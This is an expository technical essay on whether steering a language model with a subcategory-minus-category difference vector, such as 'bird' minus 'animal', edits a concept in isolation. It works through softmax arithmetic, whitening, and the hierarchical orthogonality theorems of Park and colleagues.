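# Can a Concept Be Edited Alone? Difference Vectors Between Categories and Subcategories in Neural Networks

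## Concept vectors, steering, and two meanings of editing a concept

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using internal vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to concepts that people recognise, such as the language of a text or the sex of the person it describes. Researchers use this to change a model's output by adding a vector that represents a concept to the internal vectors while the model runs. This is usually called steering.

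Every bird is an animal, so "bird" is a subcategory of the category "animal". Subtracting the vector for "animal" from the vector for "bird" gives a difference vector, and adding that vector could affect the model's output in two ways. It might change "bird" and nothing else, or it might make birds more likely relative to other animals, while the overall probability of an animal may rise, fall, or stay the same. Distinguishing these two effects requires some details of how the model produces its output.

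### From a text to a probability

The model turns the text so far, x, into a single context vector, ℓ(x), which is the output of its last layer at the last token. Every token y in the vocabulary also has a vector of its own, the token vector g(y). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, ℓ(x)·g(y), and this number is the token's score, or logit. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

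P(y | x) = exp(ℓ(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(ℓ(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "robin", "dog" and "rose", and gives them scores of 0.69, 1.10 and 1.61 as the next token after "In the garden she saw a". The exponentials of these scores are 2, 3 and 5, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The odds of "robin" against "dog" are 2 to 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −0.41. This equals the difference between the two scores, 0.69 minus 1.10, because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio.

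The probability of a concept is the total probability of its tokens. Here P(animal) is 0.5 and P(bird) is 0.2. The conditional probability P(bird | animal) is the share of the animal probability that belongs to birds, which is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

Adding a vector v to the context vector changes each token's score by v·g(y). The log-odds between two tokens therefore shift by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) regardless of the text, and doubling v doubles the shift. But a token's probability can change even when its score does not, because all tokens share one denominator. Two tokens can keep the same odds against each other while both lose probability to a third. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* against earlier steering work that had looked only at differences between scores.

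### How a concept gets a direction

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than today's models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". In the best-known example, "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is very close to "Queen". They also wrote 8,000 questions about grammatical forms ("see" is to "saw" as "return" is to what?) and answered each by doing the same arithmetic and choosing the word whose vector was closest in angle to the result. Almost 40% of the answers were right, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

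Later results were uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. Such tests rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts and already has counterexamples. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form covers only some concepts, and Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it. They would rather ask whether the hypothesis holds for one concept, in one layer of one model, on stated data. That also seems the right scope for testing the difference vector "bird" minus "animal".

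A concept's direction can be computed from word pairs by subtracting the token vector of "king" from that of "queen", doing the same for "man" and "woman" and other such pairs, and averaging the differences. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tested this on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They compared each pair's difference with a direction computed from the other pairs only. For 26 of the concepts, the differences aligned with that direction much better than differences between random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

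Concept vectors can also be computed from contrasting texts. The researcher runs the model on texts such as "She is the" and "He is the", averages the context vectors on each side, and subtracts one average from the other. If a concept has no natural opposite, the researcher subtracts a baseline instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes the model's activation on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracts the average activation over 100 unrelated nouns. Its vectors come from a layer inside the network, where much practical steering takes place, while the theory in this field mostly concerns the last layer.

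It is also possible to train a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates from the context vector whether a concept is present:

P(concept | ℓ) = σ(β·ℓ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. The vector β serves as the concept direction.

These recipes can produce different vectors for the same concept. A probe picks up anything that helps the prediction. In an example from Park and colleagues, the French texts are mostly about men, so a probe for French would partly be a probe for "male". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that averages over contrasting texts have the same weakness, because other factors can vary along with the intended one in a finite set of examples. A probe that predicts well may still be a poor tool for editing. *Do vision models know that three is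 three?* (2026) notes that a classifier can separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to the other.

Difference vectors and probes are also mismatched in a more basic way. A difference vector is a displacement that can be added to another vector, while a probe takes in a vector and returns a number. Software stores both as lists of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that rescaling the coordinates changes them in opposite ways. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

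### Causal separability and whitening

Training does not determine which inner product we should use to measure angles. Suppose two token vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. If we multiply the second coordinate of every token vector by ten and divide the second coordinate of every context vector by ten, all dot products stay the same, and so does every probability the model can produce. But the angle is now about 84 degrees. Any invertible linear change to the token vectors can be offset in the context vectors in the same way. We therefore learn nothing about the model from the claim that two concepts are at right angles unless someone has chosen an inner product and justified the choice.

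Park and colleagues base their choice of inner product on the meaning of the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations of English or French with male or female. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian do not qualify, because a word cannot make both changes at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. Under some further assumptions, it also removes the mismatch between displacements and probes, so that the same vector can be used to measure and change a concept, and adding it does not change the odds for causally separable concepts.

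Nobody can list every separable pair and solve for the inner product directly. Park and colleagues get around this with an assumption about the vocabulary. Draw a word at random from the model's list of tokens, as opposed to from running text. Learning that the word is French tells you very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary in this way, the covariance of the token vectors carries the information needed, and one can estimate a causal inner product by whitening. Whitening is a linear rescaling after which the token vectors are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. With γ(y) and λ(x) for the model's raw token and context vectors, the rescaled ones are

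g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]) and ℓ(x) = Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x).

These are the g(y) and ℓ(x) of the softmax formula above. Subtracting the average token vector, E[γ], from every token vector shifts all scores for a given text by the same amount. This does not change the softmax probabilities, so the model behaves the same.

The estimate depends partly on a convention, because the derivation leaves one free positive number for each dimension of the space. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to one and acknowledge that they have no principle that singles out this choice. The support for it is empirical. Most pairs of their 27 concepts came out nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) adds practical support, reporting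 that an automatic search for features among token vectors found nothing coherent without whitening. However, Lee and colleagues cite work in which whitening made even random vectors nearly perpendicular, so near-right angles alone are weak evidence of anything semantic.

The same study also tested steering. After the text "Long live the", the most probable next word was "king". As the researchers added more of the male-to-female direction to the context vector, "queen" took first place and "king" dropped out of the top five. In contexts like this one, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" barely moved. The theory predicts this because capitalisation is separable from gender. However, these log-odds only compare the words within each chosen pair and don't measure the pair's total probability.

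### "Bird" minus "animal"

Causal separability applies to concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender. It doesn't help decide what should stay fixed when "bird" changes, because nothing can be a bird without being an animal. The phrase "change only this concept" is therefore ambiguous in this case.

If every bird word is also an animal word, the vector for "bird" should contain everything in the vector for "animal" plus something of its own, so subtracting "animal" should leave the part specific to birds. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) gave concept directions fixed lengths, which makes this subtraction possible. They want a concept's vector to change the probability of that concept "in isolation". Their formal definition, discussed in the next section, protects narrower concepts and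 causally separable ones but does not mention broader ones.

On the isolated reading, adding "bird" minus "animal" changes the probability of "bird" and leaves the probability of every other concept unchanged, including "animal". Park, Nief and colleagues describe an ideal edit of this kind for gender. After "He is my", probability should move from "father" to "mother", while the probability of "friend" should stay exactly the same. In the bird example, P(animal) would stay the same and P(bird | animal) would rise. P(bird) is the product of the two, so it would rise by the same factor as P(bird | animal). But if birds gain probability while the total for animals is fixed, other animals, such as mammals and reptiles, must together lose the same amount. Even an isolated edit therefore has to change the probabilities of subcategories that compete with its target.

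The conditional reading is weaker. The edit changes the odds among the members of the category, so P(bird | animal) rises, but P(animal) may rise, fall, or happen to stay the same. P(bird) will often rise, but it can fall if P(animal) falls far enough.

In the toy vocabulary, each edit in the table raises the log-odds of "robin" over "dog" by 1.10, but the edits' outcomes can differ widely.

| | P(bird): "robin" | "dog" | "rose" | P(animal) | P(bird \| animal) |
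|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Isolated edit | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Conditional edit: score of "robin" up by 1.10 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Conditional edit: "robin" down by 0.69, "dog" down by 1.79 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

In the last row birds have become rarer than before, although the edit did exactly what a conditional edit should do.

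The difference between the two readings matters in practice. A developer might want to make a chatbot's refusals more polite without changing how often it refuses. "Polite refusal" is a subcategory of "refusal", so an isolated edit would do this, but a conditional edit could make nearly all refusals polite while also making the chatbot refuse twice as often, or hardly ever. Behaviours like these spread over many tokens and are harder to identify than bird words, but the arithmetic of shares and totals is the same.

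Unwanted changes are common enough to matter in practice. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally had larger side effects. When it compared methods on a broad range of side effects, no method that edits activations was better across the board than putting the request in the prompt. A narrow test can easily miss one such side effect, a change in a broader concept. Measuring only how much "robin" has gained on "dog" gives the same figure, 1.10, for all three edits in the table, so the test must also include "rose" to tell them apart.

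## The theory that predicts right angles between categories and subcategories

Park and colleagues base their 2025 theory of category trees on the requirement that a concept's vector should change that concept alone. If it changed other concepts too, there would be little reason to treat it as the vector for that concept. The right angles follow from this requirement. Park and colleagues first decide which other concepts have to stay the same, and this decision determines what one can expect of a difference vector.

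### Which concepts have to stay the same

The first definition comes from the earlier work on language and gender. A direction represents a concept if adding any positive multiple of it to any context vector raises the probability of the concept and leaves the probabilities of all causally separable concepts unchanged. This works for gender, but it is too broad for "animal". Whether a word names a mammal or a bird is not causally separable from whether it names an animal, since a word for a non-animal can be neither. So an "animal" direction that also favours mammals over birds would meet the definition, even though it mixes "animal" with "mammal".

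The problem already arises in the toy vocabulary of "robin", "dog" and "rose", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Two causally separable concepts need at least four tokens, one for each combination of values, so this vocabulary has no such pair, and the first definition requires only that P(animal) rise. Raising the score of "dog" by 1.10 meets that requirement by increasing P(animal) from 0.50 to 0.69, but it also lowers the odds of "robin" against "dog" from 2:3 to 2:9. Raising the scores of both "robin" and "dog" by 1.10 increases P(animal) to 0.75 and keeps the odds at 2:3, so only this second edit looks like a change in "animal" alone.

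To rule out the lopsided edit, Park and colleagues first define what makes one concept narrower than another. They represent each attribute, such as being a mammal, by the set of tokens that have it. One attribute is subordinate to another if all of its tokens are in the other's set. A contrast between two attributes is subordinate to a broader concept if both attributes fall under the same value of that concept. The contrast between dogs and cats is therefore subordinate to "mammal or not", because both are mammals. The contrast between dogs and eagles is not subordinate to the contrast between birds and mammals, because dogs are mammals and eagles are birds.

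The improved definition, Definition 3 in the paper, adds subordinate concepts to the list of things that must not change. A direction v represents a concept W if

P(W | ℓ + αv) > P(W | ℓ) and P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ)

for every context vector ℓ, every α > 0, and every concept Z that is either subordinate to W or causally separable with it. For contrasts that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" define, nothing is subordinate, and the old and new definitions agree.

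When Z is the contrast between mammals and birds, P(Z) in the proofs refers to the odds between the two. The probability of "bird" can still rise when that of "animal" does, and it must if the odds among animals stay the same. "Bird or not" is not subordinate to "animal or not", because the non-birds include roses as well as dogs and so don't all share one value of "animal or not".

The list contains concepts below the target and concepts that vary independently of it, but none above it. If the target is "bird", then "animal" is neither subordinate to it nor causally separable with it, so Definition 3 does not require P(animal) to stay fixed.

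Definition 3 even forces P(animal) to change. "Dog" and "rose" are both non-birds, so the contrast between them is subordinate to "bird or not", and their odds must stay at 3 to 5. If "robin" gains probability and "dog" and "rose" shrink in proportion, animals gain overall, because part of what "robin" gains comes from "rose". In the previous section's table, raising only the score of "robin" took P(animal) from 0.50 to 0.64. A vector for "bird" that satisfies Definition 3 can therefore never make an isolated edit. An isolated edit would require subtracting the vector for "animal" first, which is possible only if the vectors have definite lengths.

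### How a category vector gets its length

Definition 3 is a demanding condition. Take two animals, "dog" and "cat", and a direction u for "animal" with length one. The contrast between dogs and cats is subordinate to "animal", so adding u must not change their odds. Since adding u shifts the log-odds by u·(g(dog) − g(cat)), this product has to be zero, and "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with u. The same reasoning applies to any two non-animals, such as "rose" and "car". The animals' shared value must be larger than the non-animals', or adding u would not raise P(animal). We can then shift the origin of the token vectors, which changes no probability, so that the value for non-animals becomes zero. The result is Theorem 4:

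u·g(y) = b if y is in the category, and u·g(y) = 0 if it is not,

where b is a positive number that can differ from one category to another.

In a conference talk on the paper, Park and colleagues illustrated this with the text "I have a" and the next words "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog". Along the "animal" direction, "flower" and "car" must have the same value, and "tiger" and "dog" must share a different one. The theory therefore doesn't allow degrees of membership in a category, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is.

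The number b also supplies the missing length. Definition 5 gives the category vector the direction u and the length b. Writing v(animal) for this vector, its dot product with every animal token is b times b, which is its own squared length:

v(animal)·g(y) = |v(animal)|² for every animal token y.

So v(animal) has the same dot product with itself as with any animal token, almost as if it were the token vector of a generic animal.

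Because these vectors have lengths, they can be added and subtracted. By Corollary 6, the contrast between two attributes is the difference between their vectors. For mammals and birds, this is the sibling contrast v(bird) − v(mammal). By Theorem 4, adding it raises the score of every bird by |v(bird)|², lowers the score of every mammal by |v(mammal)|², and leaves all other scores unchanged. The construction extends "queen" minus "king" to concepts without natural word pairs, since it doesn't require matching each bird with a mammal.

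### The four right angles

Theorem 8 contains the claims about angles. It assumes that vectors satisfying Definition 3 exist for all the categories involved, and it has four parts.

| Part | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A category vector is at right angles to the difference vector of each of its subcategories | v(animal) and v(bird) − v(animal) |
| (b) | A category vector is at right angles to contrasts between its subcategories | v(animal) and v(bird) − v(mammal) |
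| (c) | A contrast between two categories is at right angles to contrasts inside one of them | v(animal) − v(plant) and v(bird) − v(mammal) |
| (d) | Successive steps down the tree are at right angles | v(bird) − v(animal) and v(owl) − v(bird) |

Part (a) is the claim of hierarchical orthogonality, and its proof is short. Start with the effect of v(bird) − v(animal) on the scores. By Theorem 4, it changes

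- every bird token by |v(bird)|² − |v(animal)|²,
- every other animal token by −|v(animal)|²,
- every remaining token by 0.

The odds between birds and other animals change, but the odds within each group don't. The difference vector is therefore a direction for the contrast between birds and other animals.

If we add v(animal) instead, every animal token gains the same amount, so the odds between birds and other animals don't change. In the whitened space from the previous section, the vector that changes a concept can also measure it, so we can measure the contrast between birds and other animals by taking the dot product of the context vector with v(bird) − v(animal). Adding v(animal) to the context vector changes this measurement by v(animal)·(v(bird) − v(animal)). Since the contrast has not changed, this product must be zero, which is part (a).

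Most of the rest is arithmetic. Part (a) is equivalent to v(animal)·v(bird) = |v(animal)|², and the same holds for every other subcategory of "animal". Subtracting the equation for "mammal" from the one for "bird" gives part (b). Multiplying out the product in part (d) and applying the equation three times leaves terms that cancel. Part (c) also needs v(plant) to be at right angles to v(bird) − v(mammal), which holds because adding v(plant) affects all non-plants equally.

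We can check these claims by hand with a small vocabulary. This example adapts one from *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose six tokens have vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. Let each category vector be the average of its members' token vectors. Each number in the table is then both a coordinate of the vector in that row and the change in the score of the token in that column when we add the vector.

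| | robin | owl | dog | trout | rose | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(animal) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| v(bird) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(bird) − v(animal) | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared length of v(animal) is four times 1/16, or 1/4, which equals its dot product with each animal token, as Definition 5 requires. The dot product of the first and last rows is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, so part (a) holds. This result depends on the vectors' lengths. This example averages the token vectors, but the post adds them up. With sums, v(animal)·v(bird) would be 2 and |v(animal)|² would be 4, so the vectors in part (a) would not be at right angles.

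By Pythagoras' theorem, part (a) also implies that |v(bird)|² equals |v(animal)|² plus the squared length of the difference vector. In this sense, the bird vector contains everything in the animal vector plus something of its own. Vectors therefore get longer further down the tree. The owl vector is the sum of the animal vector, a step from "animal" to "bird" and a step from "bird" to "owl", all at right angles to each other.

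The theory also covers concepts with several values, such as the kinds of animal. Definition 7 represents such a concept by a polytope, a flat-sided body whose corners are the vectors of its values. Three values usually give a triangle and four a tetrahedron. If a model can set the probabilities of the values freely, the polytope must be a simplex, which has one fewer dimension than it has corners. If three vectors lay on one line, for example, no movement along that line could raise the probability of one value without changing the odds between the other two. By part (b), the whole polytope is at right angles to the category vector, and its edges are the sibling contrasts. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) showed in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* that a tree with L levels and b branches at each node needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions if the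 siblings form regular simplices. They put this minimum at 38 for WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category, which is far below the 768 dimensions of the image-and-text model CLIP.

### What the proof takes for granted

The weakest step in the proof of part (a) is the last, which relies on one vector being usable both to change a concept and to measure it. In 2023, Park and colleagues proved this property for concepts defined by word pairs, using an inner product that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. "Animal" and the contrast between birds and other animals are not causally separable, and no natural word pairs define that contrast. The 2025 proof applies the property to them without a separate argument.

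We can avoid this step by assuming that v(bird) is a weighted average of the token vectors of birds. Each of those token vectors has a dot product of |v(animal)|² with v(animal), so their average does too, and part (a) follows. The six-token example works this way. However, the argument uses only the fact that bird tokens are a subset of animal tokens, and the original example in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* uses the letters a to f and made-up categories such as "blegg" and "rube". This is a reason to be cautious about what we conclude from measured right angles.

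The right angles in Theorem 8 also depend on the chosen inner product, not just on the model. The rescalings from the previous section change these angles, even though they leave the scores in Theorem 4 the same. Yao and colleagues prove that, even with an inner product, the conversion between measuring vectors and displacements stays valid only under changes of coordinates that preserve lengths and angles.

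The theory also assumes that a category is just its list of tokens. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this leaves out the attributes that make something a bird, such as having feathers and laying eggs. Xiong represents a concept as the region of the space where all of its attributes are present, so a narrower concept has more attributes. The objection has force, because the subset definition counts any selection of animal words as a subcategory of "animal". Park and colleagues accept that their polytopes also cover unnatural groupings, such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and say that natural categories are their main interest. Token lists also limit which behaviours the theory can describe. The LessWrong post points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness through single tokens, and this is also true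 of the polite refusals in the previous section.

Park and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce vectors that meet the conditions exactly. They add that in a real model, the animal words will have only roughly similar dot products with the animal vector, so the right angles can only be approximate. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes the theory as postulating ideal vectors, which makes it natural to treat any deviation in measurements as noise. The theory includes no estimate of how large the deviations should be, so it is hard to say which measured angle would count against it.

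The theory also covers only the final layer, where the context vector meets the token vectors. Whitening uses the token vectors, which have no direct equivalent in the inner layers. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the inner layers an important open question. It was still open in 2026, when three of the four researchers returned to the subject in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. In that paper, they also question whether a flat geometry, with the same lengths and angles everywhere, is right even for the final layer. They prefer to judge how close two context vectors are by how similar their output probabilities are. By that standard, the same displacement can be a large change at one context vector and a negligible one at another.

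### A subcategory minus its own category

Corollary 6 covers contrasts between two competing values of one concept, such as mammal and bird. "Bird" minus "animal" is not such a contrast, because a robin is both a bird and an animal.

Yet Park and colleagues recommend this kind of difference to other researchers. They discuss sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few interpretable features. Learning separate features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" is difficult for a sparse autoencoder, because all three vectors contain v(animal) and point in similar directions. Park and colleagues propose replacing these vectors with v(animal), v(mammal) − v(animal) and v(bird) − v(animal), which they expect to be "cleanly separated and equally interpretable".

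Theorem 8 supports only part of this. It implies that both difference vectors are at right angles to v(animal), but not that they are at right angles to each other. In the six-token example, with "dog" as the only mammal, the angle between the difference vectors for "bird" and "mammal" is about 125 degrees. If all animals were either birds or mammals, the two vectors would point in exactly opposite directions. This makes sense, because more birds among the animals would mean fewer mammals.

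In the proof of part (a), the difference vector is a direction for the contrast between birds and other animals. Park and colleagues describe this contrast as going from not being a bird to being one, "conditioned on" being an animal. The six-token example fits this description, since subtracting the vector for the remaining animals, "dog" and "trout", from v(bird) gives exactly twice the difference vector. "Bird" minus "animal" therefore points the same way as "bird" minus "every other animal" and is half as long.

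Kiho Park and Victor Veitch, who worked on the theory, kept this interpretation when they helped design a sparse autoencoder based on it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* writes the vector for "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector for "corgi | dog", using the symbol for conditional probability. In this design, the part of the network that distinguishes breeds runs only if the "dog" feature is active, so the breed features do not need to encode whether the text is about a dog.

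Other researchers have taken the theory to predict something closer to an isolated edit. Nguyen and colleagues, who use difference vectors to explain how a model classifies images, summarise its central intuition as saying that making a concept more specific should not interfere with the coarser one. Definition 3 requires the reverse, that changing "animal" does not interfere with the contrast between birds and other animals.

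The confusion is understandable because orthogonality is symmetric. Adding either v(animal) or v(bird) − v(animal) to the context vector does not change the context vector's dot product with the other. But the theory ties only the dot product with v(bird) − v(animal) to something that stays fixed in the output, the odds between birds and other animals. P(animal) depends on the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary, and the dot product with v(animal) does not determine it.

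## What adding a difference vector does to the output probabilities

Theorem 4 gives the exact change in every token's score when we add v(bird) − v(animal) to the context vector. The softmax formula turns these changes into probabilities, so we can calculate what happens to P(animal) without running a model. We assume the theory holds exactly, including its right angles, so imperfect vectors cannot explain any change in P(animal).

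### From score changes to probabilities

Softmax gives each token the weight exp(ℓ·g(y)), and the token's probability is its share of the total weight. Adding v to the context vector multiplies each weight by exp(v·g(y)), which we can call the token's factor. The new probability is

Adding the difference vector v to ℓ multiplies the probability of each token y by exp(v·g(y)), then rescales the results so they sum to 1: P(y | ℓ + v) = P(y | ℓ) · exp(v·g(y)) / Σ P(y′ | ℓ) · exp(v·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

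The denominator is the average factor across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability, so it changes with context even though the factors do not. A token's probability rises if its factor is above this average and falls if its factor is below it.

Similarly, adding the vector multiplies the odds of a category against everything else by the average factor inside the category divided by the average factor outside it. P(animal) therefore stays the same only if the two averages are equal.

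Suppose v(animal) has a squared length of 1 and v(bird) a squared length of 2. The six-token vocabulary from the previous section has these values when each token vector is two units long, so vectors with these lengths can satisfy all of Theorem 8. Adding v(bird) − v(animal) then raises the score of every bird by 1, lowers the score of every other animal by 1 and leaves the scores of non-animals unchanged. The corresponding factors are e (about 2.72) for birds, 1/e (about 0.37) for other animals and 1 for non-animals.

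### One vector in three contexts

An invented example uses three texts: "In the meadow she saw a", "In the barn she saw a" and "In the treetops she saw a". The next word is an animal with probability 0.40 after each text, but the fraction of that 0.40 that goes to birds differs.

| | Birds | Other animals | Non-animals | P(animal) | P(bird \| animal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow, before | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
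| Meadow, after | 0.277 | 0.112 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.711 |
| Barn, before | 0.010 | 0.390 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| Barn, after | 0.035 | 0.186 | 0.779 | 0.221 | 0.159 |
| Treetops, before | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.750 |
| Treetops, after | 0.562 | 0.025 | 0.413 | 0.587 | 0.957 |

For the meadow, the new weights are 0.10 × 2.718 = 0.272 for birds, 0.30 × 0.368 = 0.110 for other animals and 0.60 for the rest. They add up to 0.982, and birds and other animals together make up 0.382 of that, or 39%.

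The odds of a bird against another animal rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, in all three contexts. P(animal) barely changes in the meadow, falls by almost half in the barn and rises by almost half in the treetops. With these lengths, P(animal) stays unchanged only if birds make up 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, of the animal probability beforehand. In the meadow, their share happens to be close to that, at 25%.

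Someone who uses such a vector to get more birds will often be working with contexts like the barn, where birds are rare among the animals. There the edit raises the probability of birds from 0.010 to 0.035, but it also shifts a large share of the animals' probability to things that aren't animals.

Adding an ideal difference vector always raises P(bird). The bird vector is longer than the animal vector, so the scores of bird tokens always rise, and no other token's score does. An ideal difference vector therefore can't make birds rarer, as one of the conditional edits in the first section's table did.

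### Adding the animal vector or the bird vector

In the meadow, adding v(animal) alone raises P(animal) from 0.40 to 0.64, and birds still make up 25% of the animals. This meets Definition 3's requirements for an animal vector. Adding v(bird) alone raises P(bird) from 0.10 to 0.45 and P(animal) to 0.63. Birds now make up 71% of the animals, the same share as after adding the difference vector.

So v(bird) and v(bird) − v(animal) have the same effect on the odds among animals, and differ only in how they change P(animal). Adding v(bird) raises P(animal) by making birds more likely. Subtracting v(animal) nearly cancels this rise in the meadow, but in the barn it moves P(animal) further from its original value than v(bird) alone does. Adding v(bird) there raises P(animal) only from 0.40 to 0.44, because P(bird) starts so low, while adding the difference vector lowers it to 0.22.

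### Stronger and weaker edits

We can also add a multiple α of the difference vector. In the meadow, P(animal) falls from 0.40 to 0.37 at α = 0.55, returns to 0.40 at α = 1.10, and reaches 0.57 at α = 2. A researcher who tested only α = 1.10 would conclude that the edit was isolated. But P(animal) is unchanged at that strength only because the probability of birds has risen from 0.10 to 0.30 while that of other animals has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10.

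For small α there is a simple formula. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives how the total probability of any set of outputs responds to small changes in scores. Applied to the difference vector, its identity gives

change in P(animal) ≈ α · (P(bird) − P(other animals)) · (1 − P(animal)).

The slope is −0.12 in the meadow, −0.23 in the barn and +0.12 in the treetops. P(animal) initially rises or falls depending on whether birds or other animals are more likely at that point in the text, and the vector contains no information about which are more likely.

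*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified language model whose concepts are separate groups of tokens, with no subcategories. As steering gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. But the tokens whose scores the vector raises most keep gaining probability, and those at the other extreme keep losing it. Birds and other animals are the two extremes here, and non-animals are in between, so in the meadow the non-animals' total probability rises from 0.60 to a peak of 0.63 and then declines. The position of the peak depends on the context, both in the theorem and in this example. It is at α = 0.55 in the meadow and α = 1.83 in the barn. In the treetops it is at a negative α, so non-animals lose probability from the start. The paper also reports that token probabilities rise and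 fall in real language models.

### Why no fixed vector keeps the total

If the split of the category's probability among its members varies across contexts, no other vector would do better, even one with a different length or one that also changes the scores of non-animals.

Suppose a fixed vector multiplies the weight of every bird by A, that of every other animal by B and that of every non-animal by C. Let s be the share of birds among the animals before the edit. The average factor among animals is sA + (1 − s)B, and the average among non-animals is C, so P(animal) stays the same only if

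sA + (1 − s)B = C.

If the vector changes the odds between birds and other animals, A and B differ, so the left side is a sloping line in s and equals C for at most one value of s. Two contexts with different shares of birds therefore cannot both satisfy the equation, and the vector must change P(animal) in at least one of them. If A and B are equal, the equation can hold in every context, but then the vector doesn't change the odds between birds and other animals.

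Tokens within the same group can have different factors. Suppose two contexts divide probability differently between two animals with different factors, while everything else stays the same. The average factor among animals then differs between the contexts, but the average among non-animals does not, so the vector must change P(animal) in at least one of them. In a real model, the mix of non-animals will usually differ between contexts too. A fixed vector could then keep P(animal) constant only if the two averages always changed together, which the theory does not require.

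The proof does allow small changes. If the text is "Her favourite animal is the", nearly all the probability is already on animals, and adding the difference vector can move little of it elsewhere. If P(animal) starts at 0.98 and the share of birds is the same as in the barn example, P(animal) falls to 0.95, whereas in the barn example it falls from 0.40 to 0.22. Park, Nief and colleagues describe the same situation for word pairs. When the pairs start with almost all the probability, adding a suitable vector moves probability within them, and little leaks to other words.

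Like the theory, this result covers only the final layer. If we add a vector at an earlier layer, the layers that follow can turn it into different score changes for different texts. The impossibility proof then no longer applies, and the odds of birds against other animals are no longer guaranteed to rise by the same factor in every text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, because transformers rescale their internal vectors, the scores level off as an earlier-layer edit gets stronger, and in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt.

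### A correction for each context

The proof rules out a fixed vector, but not an edit that depends on the context. Adding v(animal) multiplies the weight of every animal by the same amount, so it can restore P(animal) without disturbing the odds among animals. In the example, the amount of v(animal) to add on top of the difference vector is

c = −ln(s·e + (1 − s)/e).

In the barn, s is 0.025, the expression in brackets is 0.427, and c is about 0.85. The combined edit raises the scores of birds by 1.85 and lowers those of other animals by 0.15. P(animal) stays at 0.40, while P(bird) rises from 0.01 to 0.06. This edit is isolated in the sense of the first section, and all of the birds' gain comes from other animals.

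In the meadow the correction is only 0.05, and in the treetops it is −0.76. We can also count from v(bird) and ask how much of v(animal) we should subtract from it:

| | Meadow | Barn | Treetops |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(animal) after adding v(bird) | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| P(animal) after adding v(bird) − v(animal) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Amount of v(animal) to subtract from v(bird) to keep P(animal) at 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.76 |
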